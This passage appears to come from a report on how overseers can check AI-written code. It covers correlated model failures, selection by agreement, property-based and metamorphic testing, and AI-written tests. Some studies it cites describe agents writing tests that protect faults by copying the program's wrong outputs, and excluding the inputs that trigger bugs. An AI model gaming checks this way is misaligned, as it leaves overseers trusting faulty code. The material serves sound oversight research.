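In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks. They had twelve models solve 224 programming contest problems in five languages. The prompts either made a plain request, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or asked for an unconventional solution. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, then looked at which further tests the remaining programs failed.

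About 66% of the pairs of programs shared significantly more failures than they would have if they had failed independently. On edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, this share rose to 72%. The average excess also rose, from 2.0 to 3.4 standard deviations. Part of this increase is probably because there were about twice as many edge-case tests, and the same correlation is easier to detect in a larger sample.

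Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much of the possible benefit voting achieved. Suppose that single programs are right on 80% of problems, and that a vote among three would be right on 90% if their failures were independent. If the actual vote is right on 84%, voting has realised 0.4 of the possible gain. The study's results were:

| How the versions were chosen | Share of gain, three versions | Share of gain, five versions |
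|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different kinds of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

An overseer who wants a second program should therefore change the model first. Changing the language helps less, and asking the same model to be creative hardly helps. Even with different models, voting didn't outperform the best single model. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reached a reliability of 0.98 alone, while the best pairing reached 0.97.

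These figures don't show that AI models are worse than people at producing independent programs. The study had no human comparison, and its prediction assumes that all tests are equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee proved that programs will share more failures than such a prediction gives whenever some inputs are harder than others.

The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs and found that different failures often had the same cause. In one problem, a program had to use the positions of certain values on a grid to work out whether they were connected. Between them, 34 partly correct programs failed 16 different sets of tests, but most had made the same basic mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of looking at the arrangement. An overseer who counts failure patterns may therefore overestimate how varied a group of programs is.

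The models, which included GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, were small or old even when the study appeared in July 2026. They also wrote programs directly from a prompt instead of working as agents. We can infer little about current agents from their failure rates. Ron and colleagues tested stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, though newer models have since replaced these too.

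### Do better models share more mistakes?

More capable models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models, drawn from a set of 71, on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. The two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies.

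Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Accurate models often agree simply because they are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. The remaining similarity rose with capability. The researchers compared only models from different developers, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

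Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time on one dataset, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. For five smaller open-weight models, which were right 66% of the time, it was 0.20.

If two judges are each wrong with probability *e* and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

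e² + ρe(1 − e)

Applied to the average figures from Hossain and colleagues, this gives:

| | Frontier judges | Smaller judges |
|---|---|---|
| One judge is wrong | 8% | 34% |
| Both judges are wrong | 5% | 16% |
| Share of one judge's errors that the other shares | 60% | 47% |
| Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong | 5% | 25% |

Agreement between two frontier judges is much more trustworthy than agreement between two smaller ones, mainly because each frontier judge is more accurate on its own. Having a second frontier judge contributes less to that trustworthiness, because it misses 60% of the first one's errors. An overseer who assumes their errors are independent would expect both to be wrong on only 0.6% of cases, but the real figure is about eight times higher.

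Other evidence goes against the trend. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, the stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, probably because they avoided the simple errors that weaker models had in common. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks and found that the errors of the two best, Claude and Gemini, were nearly uncorrelated (0.12), while the correlation among the weaker models averaged 0.90. However, this result covers only one pair of strong models. It shows that they struggled with different tasks, but not whether they would give different wrong answers to the same task.

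Mistakes in the answer key could also produce a false trend. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 questions in a large benchmark, and on some of those questions all 37 chose the same answer. When that many models agree, the key may be wrong and is worth checking.

Wrong labels can make good models' errors look much more correlated than they are. Suppose that 4% of the labels in a dataset like Hossain and colleagues' are wrong, and that two judges independently make real mistakes on 4% of cases. Both will appear to be right about 92% of the time, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.46. For two judges who are really wrong a third of the time, the same labels produce a correlation of only 0.02. Hossain and colleagues found that bad labels had little effect, but they report this for their ten smaller judges, where the effect would be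 small anyway.

The evidence suggests that more capable models share a larger proportion of their mistakes, but it is not conclusive for code. Most of it comes from multiple-choice questions or choices between two responses, where wrong answers match more easily than the outputs of faulty programs do. Capability alone also does not determine how alike two models are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that, among 38 models, the pairs that generated text most differently had about half as much correlated failure as the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of their responses were almost unrelated to correlated failure.

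Even when every pair of models fails together as often as independence predicts, a larger group may not. Suppose three models face four equally common kinds of input. In one case, no model fails on the first kind, and a different pair fails on each of the others. In another case, all three fail on the first kind, and a different model fails alone on each of the others. In both cases, each model fails half the time and each pair fails together a quarter of the time, as independence predicts. But the three models never all fail together in the first case, while they do so a quarter of the time in the second.

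Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, directly measured how often all the models in a group fail on the same problem. All 18 models failed on five of 63 hard programming problems, or about 8%, so voting could not have selected a correct answer on those five. This rate was about three times what Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, although five problems are too few for a precise estimate. The models may not all have produced the same wrong output, so comparing their outputs might still have revealed an error.

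Usually at least one model is right, but voting doesn't reliably select the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

### Choosing a program by agreement

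Before anyone had measured these correlations in detail, researchers were already using agreement to choose between AI-written programs. *CodeT* (2022) introduced a well-known method, which *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) sets out as follows:

1. A model writes many candidate programs for a task and, separately, many tests.
2. A computer runs every program on every test.
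3. It puts programs that pass exactly the same tests into one group.
4. It ranks the groups by how many programs they contain and how many tests they pass, then selects a program from the top group.

This improved results on several benchmarks. It works when correct programs behave alike and incorrect ones behave differently from one another, but it fails when one mistake is more common than the right answer.

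*Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that must replace the question marks in a string with letters so that a second string appears in it, in order but possibly with gaps. For "ab??e" and "abcde", the answer is "abcde". When asked for this program many times, GPT-4o wrote a correct one only 7% of the time. The most common wrong version, which reports that "ab??e" has no solution, appeared 23% of the time, so choosing the most common behaviour would select the wrong program. Tests written by the same model did not identify a correct program either.

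In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) found that picking the candidate programs most similar to the rest favoured common mistakes, a problem they call the "popularity trap". Picking programs that differed from each other kept more correct solutions in the selection, but someone still has to work out which of the selected programs is correct.

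### Disagreement as a warning

An overseer can avoid the popularity trap by not asking the candidates to choose a winner. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, instead measure incoherence, the probability that two programs a model writes for the same task give different outputs on a random input. If two outputs differ, at least one must be wrong. The chance that at least one of two programs is wrong is at most twice the chance that a single one is. So if E is the probability that a program gives a wrong output, and I is the incoherence,

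I ≤ 2E

If the programs disagree 10% of the time, a typical program must be wrong at least 5% of the time. The overseer learns this without knowing any right answer. The disagreement rate doesn't set an upper limit on the error, because programs that all make the same mistakes never disagree.

Valentin and colleagues tested the method with 16 models on two sets of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. For each task, a model wrote ten programs, and the researchers compared the programs' outputs on about a thousand inputs. Disagreement between the programs revealed a problem in 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks where at least some outputs were wrong.

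More programs helped, but with diminishing returns. For GPT-4o, the detection rates were:

| Programs per task | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 33% |
| 5 | 64% | 58% |
| 10 | 72% | 70% |
| 50 | 81% | 82% |

Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 made less difference, raising detection on MBPP only from 68% to 74%. Making the model's choices more random raised detection from 54% to 81%, but this gain is harder to interpret because randomness can also introduce new mistakes, and scattered mistakes are the easiest to detect.

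The errors the method missed are more worrying. When the programs for an MBPP task agreed on every input, their outputs were still wrong 19% of the time on average, compared with 30% across all tasks. On HumanEval, the error rate was 5% when the programs agreed and about 11% across all tasks. Some of these cases may reflect unclear task descriptions or faulty reference programs rather than bad code. An unclear description is still a problem for an overseer, because all the programs may be based on the same misreading of the request.

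Valentin and colleagues report no false alarms, and their inequality guarantees there are none if each input has only one right output. But many real tasks have several right outputs for the same input. In Dai and colleagues' string problem, the inputs "??" and "a" can give "aa", "ab" or many other answers. The overseer has to decide which differences matter before comparing outputs, or correct programs will cause false alarms.

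Other recent papers suggest ways to learn more from comparing programs. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) found that disagreement among programs from several models generally tracked correctness better than disagreement among programs from one. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) argues for measuring how much programs disagree as well as whether they do, since a difference on one input in ten may not mean the same thing as a difference on every input.

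A model's confidence is a poor indicator of whether its code is correct. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) examined the probabilities that a model assigned to each piece of text as it wrote a program. The probabilities for correct and incorrect programs largely overlapped, so a model can write a faulty program with high confidence.

Dai and colleagues tried to make shared mistakes less likely by changing the task. They had models solve both the original problem and a related one that needed a different method, then checked whether the two programs were consistent. For example, they could pair a program that writes dates as text with one that reads them back. If the second program doesn't recover the original date, at least one of them is wrong. With models from 2024 and 2025, this approach raised the chance of selecting a correct program by 16% over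 the alternatives, and it found the rare correct program in the string problem. It still depends on the model interpreting the request correctly. If the user wants the day before the month and the model puts the month first in both programs, every date will come back unchanged.

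## What can checks of general properties catch?

A property is a condition that must hold for every valid input. For example, a date written as text and read back must stay the same. An overseer can often state a property without knowing the right output for any particular input, and a computer can then check it on thousands of inputs.

### Stating a rule and looking for exceptions

Claessen and Hughes, in *QuickCheck* (2000), described a tool that automates such checks for programs in the language Haskell. The method, property-based testing, has four steps:

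1. State a property that the program's output must have.
2. Write a generator, which is a small program that produces random valid inputs.
3. Run the program on many generated inputs and check the property each time. QuickCheck tries 100 by default.
4. If an input violates the property, keep simplifying it for as long as it still does. Testers call this shrinking.

The most widely used tool of this kind is Hypothesis, for the language Python. Its developers have collected 28,928 tests that use it, from 1,529 software projects. Here is a Hypothesis test of a faulty sorting function, adapted from *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026):

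```python
from collections import Counter
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

def sort(xs):
    if not xs:
        return []
    p = xs[0]
    smaller = [x for x in xs if x < p]
    larger = [x for x in xs if x > p]
    return sort(smaller) + [p] + sort(larger)

@given(st.lists(st.integers()))           # the generator
def test_sort(xs):
    ys = sort(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))   # in order
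    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(xs)                # same elements
```

The function takes the first element, p, sorts the smaller and larger elements separately, and joins the results. Elements equal to p belong to neither group, so the function drops every repeat. A developer who tried [3, 1, 2] would see the right answer. The first check never fails because the output is always in order, but the second fails as soon as Hypothesis generates a list with a repeated number. If that list is [12, −5, 88, 12], shrinking removes the irrelevant elements and moves the remaining numbers towards zero. The developer then sees [0, 0], which makes the cause fairly obvious.

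### Kinds of property

Developers who are new to this method often can't think of any properties to test. *How to Specify It!* (Hughes, 2020) starts with the example of a function that reverses a list. A developer can easily write a test that [1, 2, 3] should become [3, 2, 1]. But predicting the output for a random list requires a second reversing function, which takes as much work to write and may contain the same misconception. The developer can instead state something that must be true of the output.

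Hughes's main example is a data structure that works like a phone book, storing a value (a number) under a key (a name). Most of the properties below come from Hughes, and each has at least one useless program that satisfies it:

| Kind of property | Example | Wrong program that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | After any change, the names are still in order | Always returns an empty phone book |
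| Postcondition | After someone adds a name, looking it up gives the new number | Deletes all the other entries |
| Round trip | Reversing a list twice gives the original list | Returns the list unchanged |
| Comparison with a simple model | The phone book has the same contents as a plain sorted list that went through the same changes | Makes the same mistake as the model |
| Metamorphic relation | Adding two different names in either order gives the same contents | Ignores every addition |

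Round trips suit programs that store or translate information. Increment's *In praise of property-based testing* describes a test of a Python interface to Argon2, a library that scrambles passwords so websites can store them safely. The test scrambled a password under many settings and checked that the original still matched the scrambled version. It exposed a bug caused by a wrong assumption about which inputs were valid.

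A simple model used to check a program can be slow, because it only has to be correct. For example, a tester can check a fast route-finding program on small maps by comparing its answers with those of a program that tries every possible route. Oliveira (2026), in *Property-Based Testing in Python*, examined 367 property tests people had written for 244 projects. Comparison with another oracle was the most common kind, at about 30% of the tests.

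### Testing a route planner without knowing the best route

Metamorphic relations are useful when nobody can calculate the right output, even slowly. The tester runs the program on one input, changes the input in a known way, runs the program again and checks how the two outputs relate. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) traces the method to a 1998 report by Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues.

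Suppose an agent delivers a program that finds the quickest driving route across a country. Nobody knows the quickest time between two distant towns, but the answers must fit together:

- **Going through a third town can't be quicker.** If the program gives 50 minutes from A to C, 20 minutes from A to B and 25 minutes from B to C, at least one answer is wrong, because driving through B takes only 45 minutes.
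- **Closing a road can't make a journey quicker.** A driver could have avoided that road anyway.
- **The return journey takes equally long.** Segura and colleagues give this relation for the length of a shortest path. It holds on a map where every road works equally well in both directions, but one-way streets would cause false alarms.

If a program violates a correct relation, it must have a fault, even if the tester can't tell which output is wrong. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a metamorphic relation as a necessary condition for correctness. It is not a sufficient condition, because a faulty program can satisfy it too. For example, a route planner that ignores every motorway satisfies all three relations, since its routes would all be correct if there were no motorways.

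The method takes little effort once someone has found a good relation. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) points out that one relation can be used to check any number of generated inputs. But relations that hold only approximately cause many false alarms. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on language models, using relations such as "paraphrasing the input should not change the output". They examined 937 violations by hand and found that only about 62% were real faults. In other cases, the paraphrase had changed the meaning or both outputs were acceptable. Numerical programs and route planners allow much more exact relations, but a tester can still get one wrong, as in the example of the one-way streets.

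### True properties that miss the mistake

Many agents' programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment used the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. For the points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1), this gives a radius of 13 instead of 5. Suppose an overseer tests a program with this mistake against seven properties, all of which are true of the smallest circle:

| Property | What the faulty program does | Verdict |
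|---|---|---|
| Moving all the points by the same amount moves the circle with them | The radius stays at 13 | passes |
| Rotating the points does not change the radius | The radius stays at 13 | passes |
| Doubling all the coordinates doubles the radius | The radius becomes 26 | passes |
| The order of the points does not matter | The circle stays the same | passes |
| The circle contains all the points | All three lie on its edge | passes |
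| The radius is at most the longest distance between two points, divided by √3 | 13 is more than 10/√3, or about 5.77 | fails |
| Moving a point to another place inside the circle does not increase the radius | Moving (5,1) to (5,0.5) increases the radius to 25.25 | fails |

The first five checks would pass for any triangle, because the circle through its three corners also has these properties. The faulty program gives the right answer to a similar question that leaves out the word "smallest", so the overseer needs a property that tests whether the circle is the smallest.

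The limit in the sixth row follows from school geometry. Let d be the length of the longest side of the triangle formed by the points, and let α be the angle opposite that side, which is the largest angle in the triangle.

1. If α is 90 degrees or more, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter. Its radius is d/2, which is less than d/√3.
2. If α is less than 90 degrees, the smallest circle passes through all three points, and its radius is d/(2 sin α). The three angles add up to 180 degrees, so the largest is at least 60 degrees. This makes sin α at least √3/2 and the radius at most d/√3.

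The limit is still only a partial oracle. The faulty program uses d/(2 sin α) for every triangle, which exceeds the limit only when α is more than 120 degrees. For the points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,4), α is about 103 degrees, so the program's answer of 5.125 passes the check even though the correct radius is 5. If each coordinate comes from the same normal distribution, the program is wrong for 75% of triangles and exceeds the limit for about 44%. A hundred such triangles would therefore almost certainly expose the error.

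The last property in the table takes less geometry to work out. If one of the points moves to another place inside the circle, the old circle still contains all three, so the smallest circle around them can't be larger. Checking this metamorphic relation can expose the mistake even when the program's first answer was right.

*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes a similar gap in the tests for an air traffic control simulator. Aircraft waiting to land fly repeated circuits over a fixed point. In one live session, an aircraft flew a correctly shaped circuit 8.5 nautical miles from that point and never crossed it. The property tests for these circuits all passed because they checked the order of the manoeuvres but not the aircraft's position.

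The simulator's collision-avoidance tests had an equally important gap. They checked that an emergency instruction overrode the air traffic controller and lasted long enough. But no test required that when two aircraft are about to collide, one climbs and the other descends, as they should. Of 253 mutants in that part of the program, 165 survived both the property tests and the ordinary ones.

To look for such gaps, an overseer can take each important word or phrase in the request, such as "smallest", "all" or "over this point", and ask which property would fail if the program ignored it.

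### How many faults do property tests find?

Hughes compared the kinds of property on eight faulty versions of the phone-book program:

| Kind of property | Faulty versions detected | Average number of random inputs before a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Invariants | 3 of 8 | not measured |
| Postconditions | 8 of 8 | 77 |
| Metamorphic relations | 8 of 8 | 56 |
| Comparison with a model | 8 of 8 | 5.8 |

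The averages leave out one fault that corrupted the test inputs themselves, and they count only properties that could detect the fault in question.

Comparing results with the model worked so well partly because it checked more of each output. To find one fault in merging two phone books, comparing the whole result with the model took 8.4 inputs on average, while looking up one random name in the result took 50. The two properties are logically equivalent, but looking up a single name often missed the incorrect entry.

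Many of the metamorphic relations detected only a few faults each, but together they detected them all. All eight faulty versions violated one relation that combined adding, deleting and merging. These results are encouraging for work that nobody can model, although Hughes planted the faults, and good relations are easier to find for a phone book than for a climate simulation. Hughes recommends testing against a model when time is short, unless the model would be so complicated that it might contain the same bugs as the program.

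Individual property tests of real software also do well. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, Ravi and Coblenz (2025) evaluated the tests of 40 projects using mutants, which are copies of a program with small faults added deliberately. The average property test detected about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test, which checks a particular example. The most effective kinds were basic, such as tests for unexpected errors, for a certain item in a collection, or for the type of a result.

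But the projects' unit tests detected more mutants in total. According to Canedo, the two kinds of test together detected 1,610 mutants. The unit tests found 1,365 of these, and the property tests found 467, including 245 that the unit tests had missed. Canedo's own property tests added much less. They detected only three of 366 mutants that the simulator's existing tests had missed, although they detected between 6 and 33 times as many mutants per test. The simulator already had 3,819 tests, which is unusually many. A handful of properties would probably add more to an agent's new program, which may come with very few tests.

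Some of Canedo's property tests were weak because they took the expected value from the program they were testing. One test required an aircraft's circuit to be twice as wide as its turning radius, give or take 6%. It calculated the radius with the simulator's own function, at the speed the aircraft was flying. When a mutant version of the program lowered the speed from 230 to 200 knots, the circuit shrank by 24%. The expected width shrank equally, so the test passed, and no number of extra inputs would have exposed the fault.

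Canedo then calculated the expected values from published flight rules. With the same checks and inputs, the tests detected 21 of 46 mutants in that part of the program, up from 12. When Canedo did the reverse and made a good test read its expected value from the program, detection fell from 18 of 19 mutants to 14. These results come from one simulator, and AI agents wrote much of its code and its property tests. But an overseer can easily check any property test for the same weakness by asking where its expected value comes from.

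### Inputs that the generator rarely produces

Even a good property can't expose a fault unless the generator produces an input that triggers the fault. The faulty sorting function fails only on lists with repeats. If a generator drew ten numbers uniformly from all 64-bit integers, only about one list in 400 quadrillion would contain a repeat, so in practice the function would pass every test.

QuickCheck favours small integers, and two of them are equal about 3.3% of the time. Even so, Hughes found that a randomly chosen name was missing from the random phone book in 79% of tests. Much of the testing therefore checked that adding one name did not also add an unrelated one. When Hughes drew the names from a smaller range, the chosen name was missing in 45% of tests.

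Generating inputs is even harder when valid ones are rare. The simplest approach is to generate inputs at random and discard the invalid ones, but this can mean discarding nearly all of them. In *Etna* (Keles, Shi and colleagues, 2026), only 1% of the first thousand trees that one tool generated were valid for a program that required the entries to be in order. On a larger set of Haskell tasks, a generator handwritten for the data reliably exposed every planted fault within a minute, while an automatically derived one failed on 43 of 167 tasks.

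Larger test inputs don't always help find faults, although testers often prefer them because they exercise more of the program at once. One of the faults that Keles and colleagues studied appeared only when two randomly chosen keys were the same. The range of keys grew with the size of the tree, so a match was ten times rarer with 30 entries than with three.

Testers can also exclude the important inputs themselves. Hughes first required that adding two entries in either order give the same phone book. QuickCheck found an exception, which was adding the same name twice with different numbers. The program was right to keep the later number, so the property was wrong. There were two ways to correct it:

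- Ignore cases in which the names are the same. This version detected one of the eight faulty programs.
- State that the later number must win when the names are the same. This version detected three.

Ignoring the awkward case stops the false alarm but also hides any fault that occurs only in that case. AI agents make this mistake too. Jing and colleagues studied a sample of planted bugs that agents' property tests had missed. In 31% of cases, the agent had told Hypothesis to discard the inputs that would have triggered the bug. In another 31%, the generator's range of values was wrong.

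Running more tests helps only partly. Ravi and Coblenz found that 76% of the mutants that property tests detected failed within the first 20 inputs. This suggests that a long run adds little, although the figure excludes faults that the generator never reached. Counting what the generator produces is more useful. An overseer can ask an agent to report how many of its test lists contained repeats, how many were empty and how many inputs the tool discarded. If no list contained a repeat, the tests did not check how the code handles repeats, no matter how many passed.

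### Behaviour that the program does not show

A property can only refer to what the tester can observe. Suppose a function transfers money between two accounts and returns the sender's new balance. A test can check that this balance fell by the right amount, but it would still pass if the function never credited the recipient. To catch that error, the tester also has to read the recipient's balance.

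Hughes's properties are for functions whose output depends only on their input. Many programs also store information that affects later results but doesn't appear in the output. To test these programs, Hughes recommends generating sequences of operations and comparing the program with a model after each operation. For example, finding a fault that appears only when someone cancels a booking and then restores it requires a sequence that includes both steps. Jing and colleagues list other faults that are hard to test for with properties, such as errors in how a screen looks or faults that depend on the order in which network messages arrive.

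The circle mistake was also partly hidden, because the missile-defence program reports only whether the points fit. A tester can't compare the radius it calculated with the limit of d/√3, but can check that the program reports a fit whenever the allowed radius is at least d/√3.

But for the points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1), the rewritten property exposes the mistake only if the allowed radius is between 5.77 and 13. A generator that picks a radius between 0 and 100 would choose one in that range about 7% of the time for these points, and less often for triangles where the two circles are closer in size. An overseer who can ask for changes should have the program return the circle's centre and radius along with its answer.

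## Can AI agents write trustworthy tests for AI-written code?

Someone has to think of the properties, write the generators and choose the expected values, and an agent now often does this. If the agent also wrote the program, the tests can repeat the program's mistakes.

Suppose an agent writes the leap-year function but forgets the rule about centuries, so the function returns "true" for 1900. The agent could then write a wrong test in two ways. It might run the function on 1900, see "true" and write a test that expects "true". Or it might ignore the code and write the same test because it still believes every fourth year is a leap year. The test passes in both cases. Hiding the code from the test writer prevents the first mistake but not the second. If someone later corrects the function, the test will fail, and the correction will look like a new bug.

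Mughal and Bilal point out that tests copied from the code catch later changes but not a bug that is already there. Developers call this regression testing. It suits old code that people have relied on for years much better than code an agent has just written.

### Tests that protect a fault

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often generated tests copy a fault. The researchers inserted small faults near the changed code in 145 past pull requests from three large Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas). They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that some other test could detect. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, the code from before the change and the faulty code from after it, but not the correct version. The model wrote a test for the changed lines and had up to six turns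 to revise the test until it passed.

The researchers then ran every test on both the faulty and the correct code:

| On the faulty code | On the correct code | What the test does | Share of tests, by project |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails | passes | reveals the fault | 2.4–4.8% |
| passes | fails | protects the fault | 8.4–16.9% |
| passes | passes | does not notice the fault | 41.4–69.5% |
| fails | fails | expects something wrong or cannot run | 15.9–37.0% |

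One of the inserted faults made a SciPy function raise an error when called with its default settings. The generated test required that error.

The tests were between 3.5 and 6.5 times as likely to protect a fault as to reveal it. Part of this gap arose because the model had to keep revising its test until it passed on the faulty code. The few tests that revealed a fault were still failing when the model ran out of turns. The researchers kept them for the comparison, but ordinary test generators discard such tests. A stronger model might notice more faults, but it would face the same pressure if every test had to pass on the current code.

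Tests that protect a fault also tend to stay in place. Charoosaei and colleagues followed them through later pull requests, and 83% to 91% still protected their fault at the end. Nearly all the others stopped doing so because developers rewrote the faulty code, not because anyone discovered the fault.

Working out the right output is the hard part of writing a test, so it is tempting to copy the program's output instead. In *Nexus*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano write tests from descriptions of functions and examined the ones that were wrong. Across six benchmarks, 80% to 91% of the wrong tests had a faulty expected output, and the rest had a faulty input. Current models predict outputs much better than this small one did, but an agent that can run the code can still copy the result without predicting what it should be.

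### Tests that check very little

A test can also be useless because it hardly checks the result. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined the changes to 86,156 test files in pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub. They sorted the changes by the checks they contained:

- **Strong oracle.** The test compares a value with an expected one, or checks for a particular error, type or item in a collection.
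- **Weak oracle.** The test checks only that something exists, that a condition is true, that the program called a certain function, or that the output matches a saved copy.
- **No oracle.** The test runs the code without any check.

In 80.2% of cases, the agent had added only a weak oracle or none. This figure understates the tests' quality, because an agent may have edited one line of a file that already contained good checks. Among newly created files, which avoid this problem, the share with a strong oracle ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so today's agents may do better.

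Banik and colleagues' software recognised oracles by the form of the code, so an oracle it classed as strong may still be incorrect. The test that expects "true" for 1900 would count as strong because it compares a value. A test that calls a function to check whether a list is sorted would count as weak because it only checks that a condition is true. An overseer could still use such a scan to find test files that check nothing.

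### A test writer needs to know the rules

In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) studied whether better information leads to better tests. Claude models wrote small Python functions from short descriptions that left out some of the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests without seeing the code. Hand-written tests, which no model saw, found faults in 30 of the 48 functions.

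| What the test writer received | Faulty functions detected |
|---|---|
| Short description | 0 of 30 |
| Short description, with twice as many tests to write | 3 of 30 |
| Short description, with instructions to plan the tests first | 2 of 30 |
| Short description, with instructions to try edge cases and invalid inputs | 18 of 30 |
| Short description, with instructions to write property tests | 28 of 30 |
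| All the rules, in a paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| All the rules, in a list with one test for each | 30 of 30 |

Writing more tests barely helped. The test writer needed to know the rules or to try a wide range of inputs. For example, one function was supposed to move a number into a given range and reject any range whose lower limit was above its upper limit. With general instructions to try edge cases, the test writer exposed the missing check in only two of six faulty versions.

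Tests written without the rules also rejected correct code in 33% of checks on three further tasks, compared with none for tests written with the rules. One function turned positive whole numbers into spreadsheet column names, so that 1 became A. All three sets of tests written without the rules required an error for 0, while the reference program returned empty text. The request covered only positive numbers, so neither behaviour was wrong.

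An agent that trusts such a test may damage its own program. In another task, a function had to write durations as text and omit any unit that was zero. Tests written without this rule expected "1h 0m 0s" instead of "1h", and the repairs moved the code towards the wrong format.

The experiment somewhat exaggerates how much a specification improves testing, because Haeri and Ghelichi gave the rules to some of the test writers but never to the models that wrote the functions. Many of the faults therefore broke rules that those models had not seen. In practice, an overseer with a list of rules should give it to both the model writing the code and the one writing the tests. On eight algorithmic tasks with complete descriptions, the models that wrote the functions made no mistakes.

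Haeri and Ghelichi also deliberately damaged the specification. When they removed the rules about invalid inputs, the tests detected only 6 of the 30 faulty functions, although the remaining tests were all correct. When they added a false rule that allowed the fault, the tests still detected all 30, but 17% of the tests contradicted the correct behaviour. Haeri and Ghelichi describe both problems as visible. I expect a missing rule to be much harder to notice in practice than a false one, because every test can pass when none of them checks the missing rule.

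### Agents that hunt for bugs

Mature software has documentation that people wrote and used long before agents worked on it, so an agent can take properties from that documentation instead of relying on its own reading of a request. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent that reads a piece of software and its documentation, proposes properties and tests them with Hypothesis. When a test fails, the agent decides whether the test or the program is wrong, and reports only what it considers real bugs.

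The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, examined 933 modules from 100 Python packages and produced 984 reports. The model then scored the reports, and the researchers reviewed 50 chosen at random from the top-scoring 80%. They judged that 28 described real bugs (56%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 70%) and that 16 were worth reporting to the developers.

Some of the bugs were in widely used software. In the numerical library NumPy, a function that draws random numbers from a distribution with no negative values sometimes returned negative numbers because of rounding errors. NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix.

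A false alarm can look reasonable. In one report, the agent found that a function for calculating the date of Easter did not return a Sunday in some years. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can also give dates in the older Julian calendar, though they agreed that it was confusing. Even specialists find it hard to say what counts as a bug without knowing what a package's developers intended. The two researchers who reviewed the reports often disagreed at first, and their agreement score was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

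Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, gave almost the same agent a newer model, Claude Opus 5, and ten large programs. These included the database PostgreSQL, the compilers GCC and Clang, and the machine-learning library PyTorch. Two of their results seem to conflict:

- The researchers examined 30 of the distinct failures that the agent's tests produced, and only 9 were real faults (30%, with a 95% interval of 17% to 48%).
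- They sent 180 bug reports to the programs' maintainers, who had rejected only 3 when the study appeared.

The reports had been checked much more than the failures. After the tests ran, an AI agent discarded what it took to be false alarms. The researchers then read each candidate they planned to report and reproduced it on the latest version of the program. The low rejection rate therefore reflects the whole process, including the human work. An overseer who receives only raw test failures should expect to investigate about three for every real fault.

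Maintainers had confirmed 109 of the 180 reports and not yet decided on 68. Other people had already reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, which left 65 new ones, spread across all ten programs. Of the 180 reports, 24 concerned crashes, unhandled errors or hangs. The rest concerned wrong results, which a check for crashes would have missed. For example, replacing text in an empty string in the database ArangoDB returned no value instead of an empty string.

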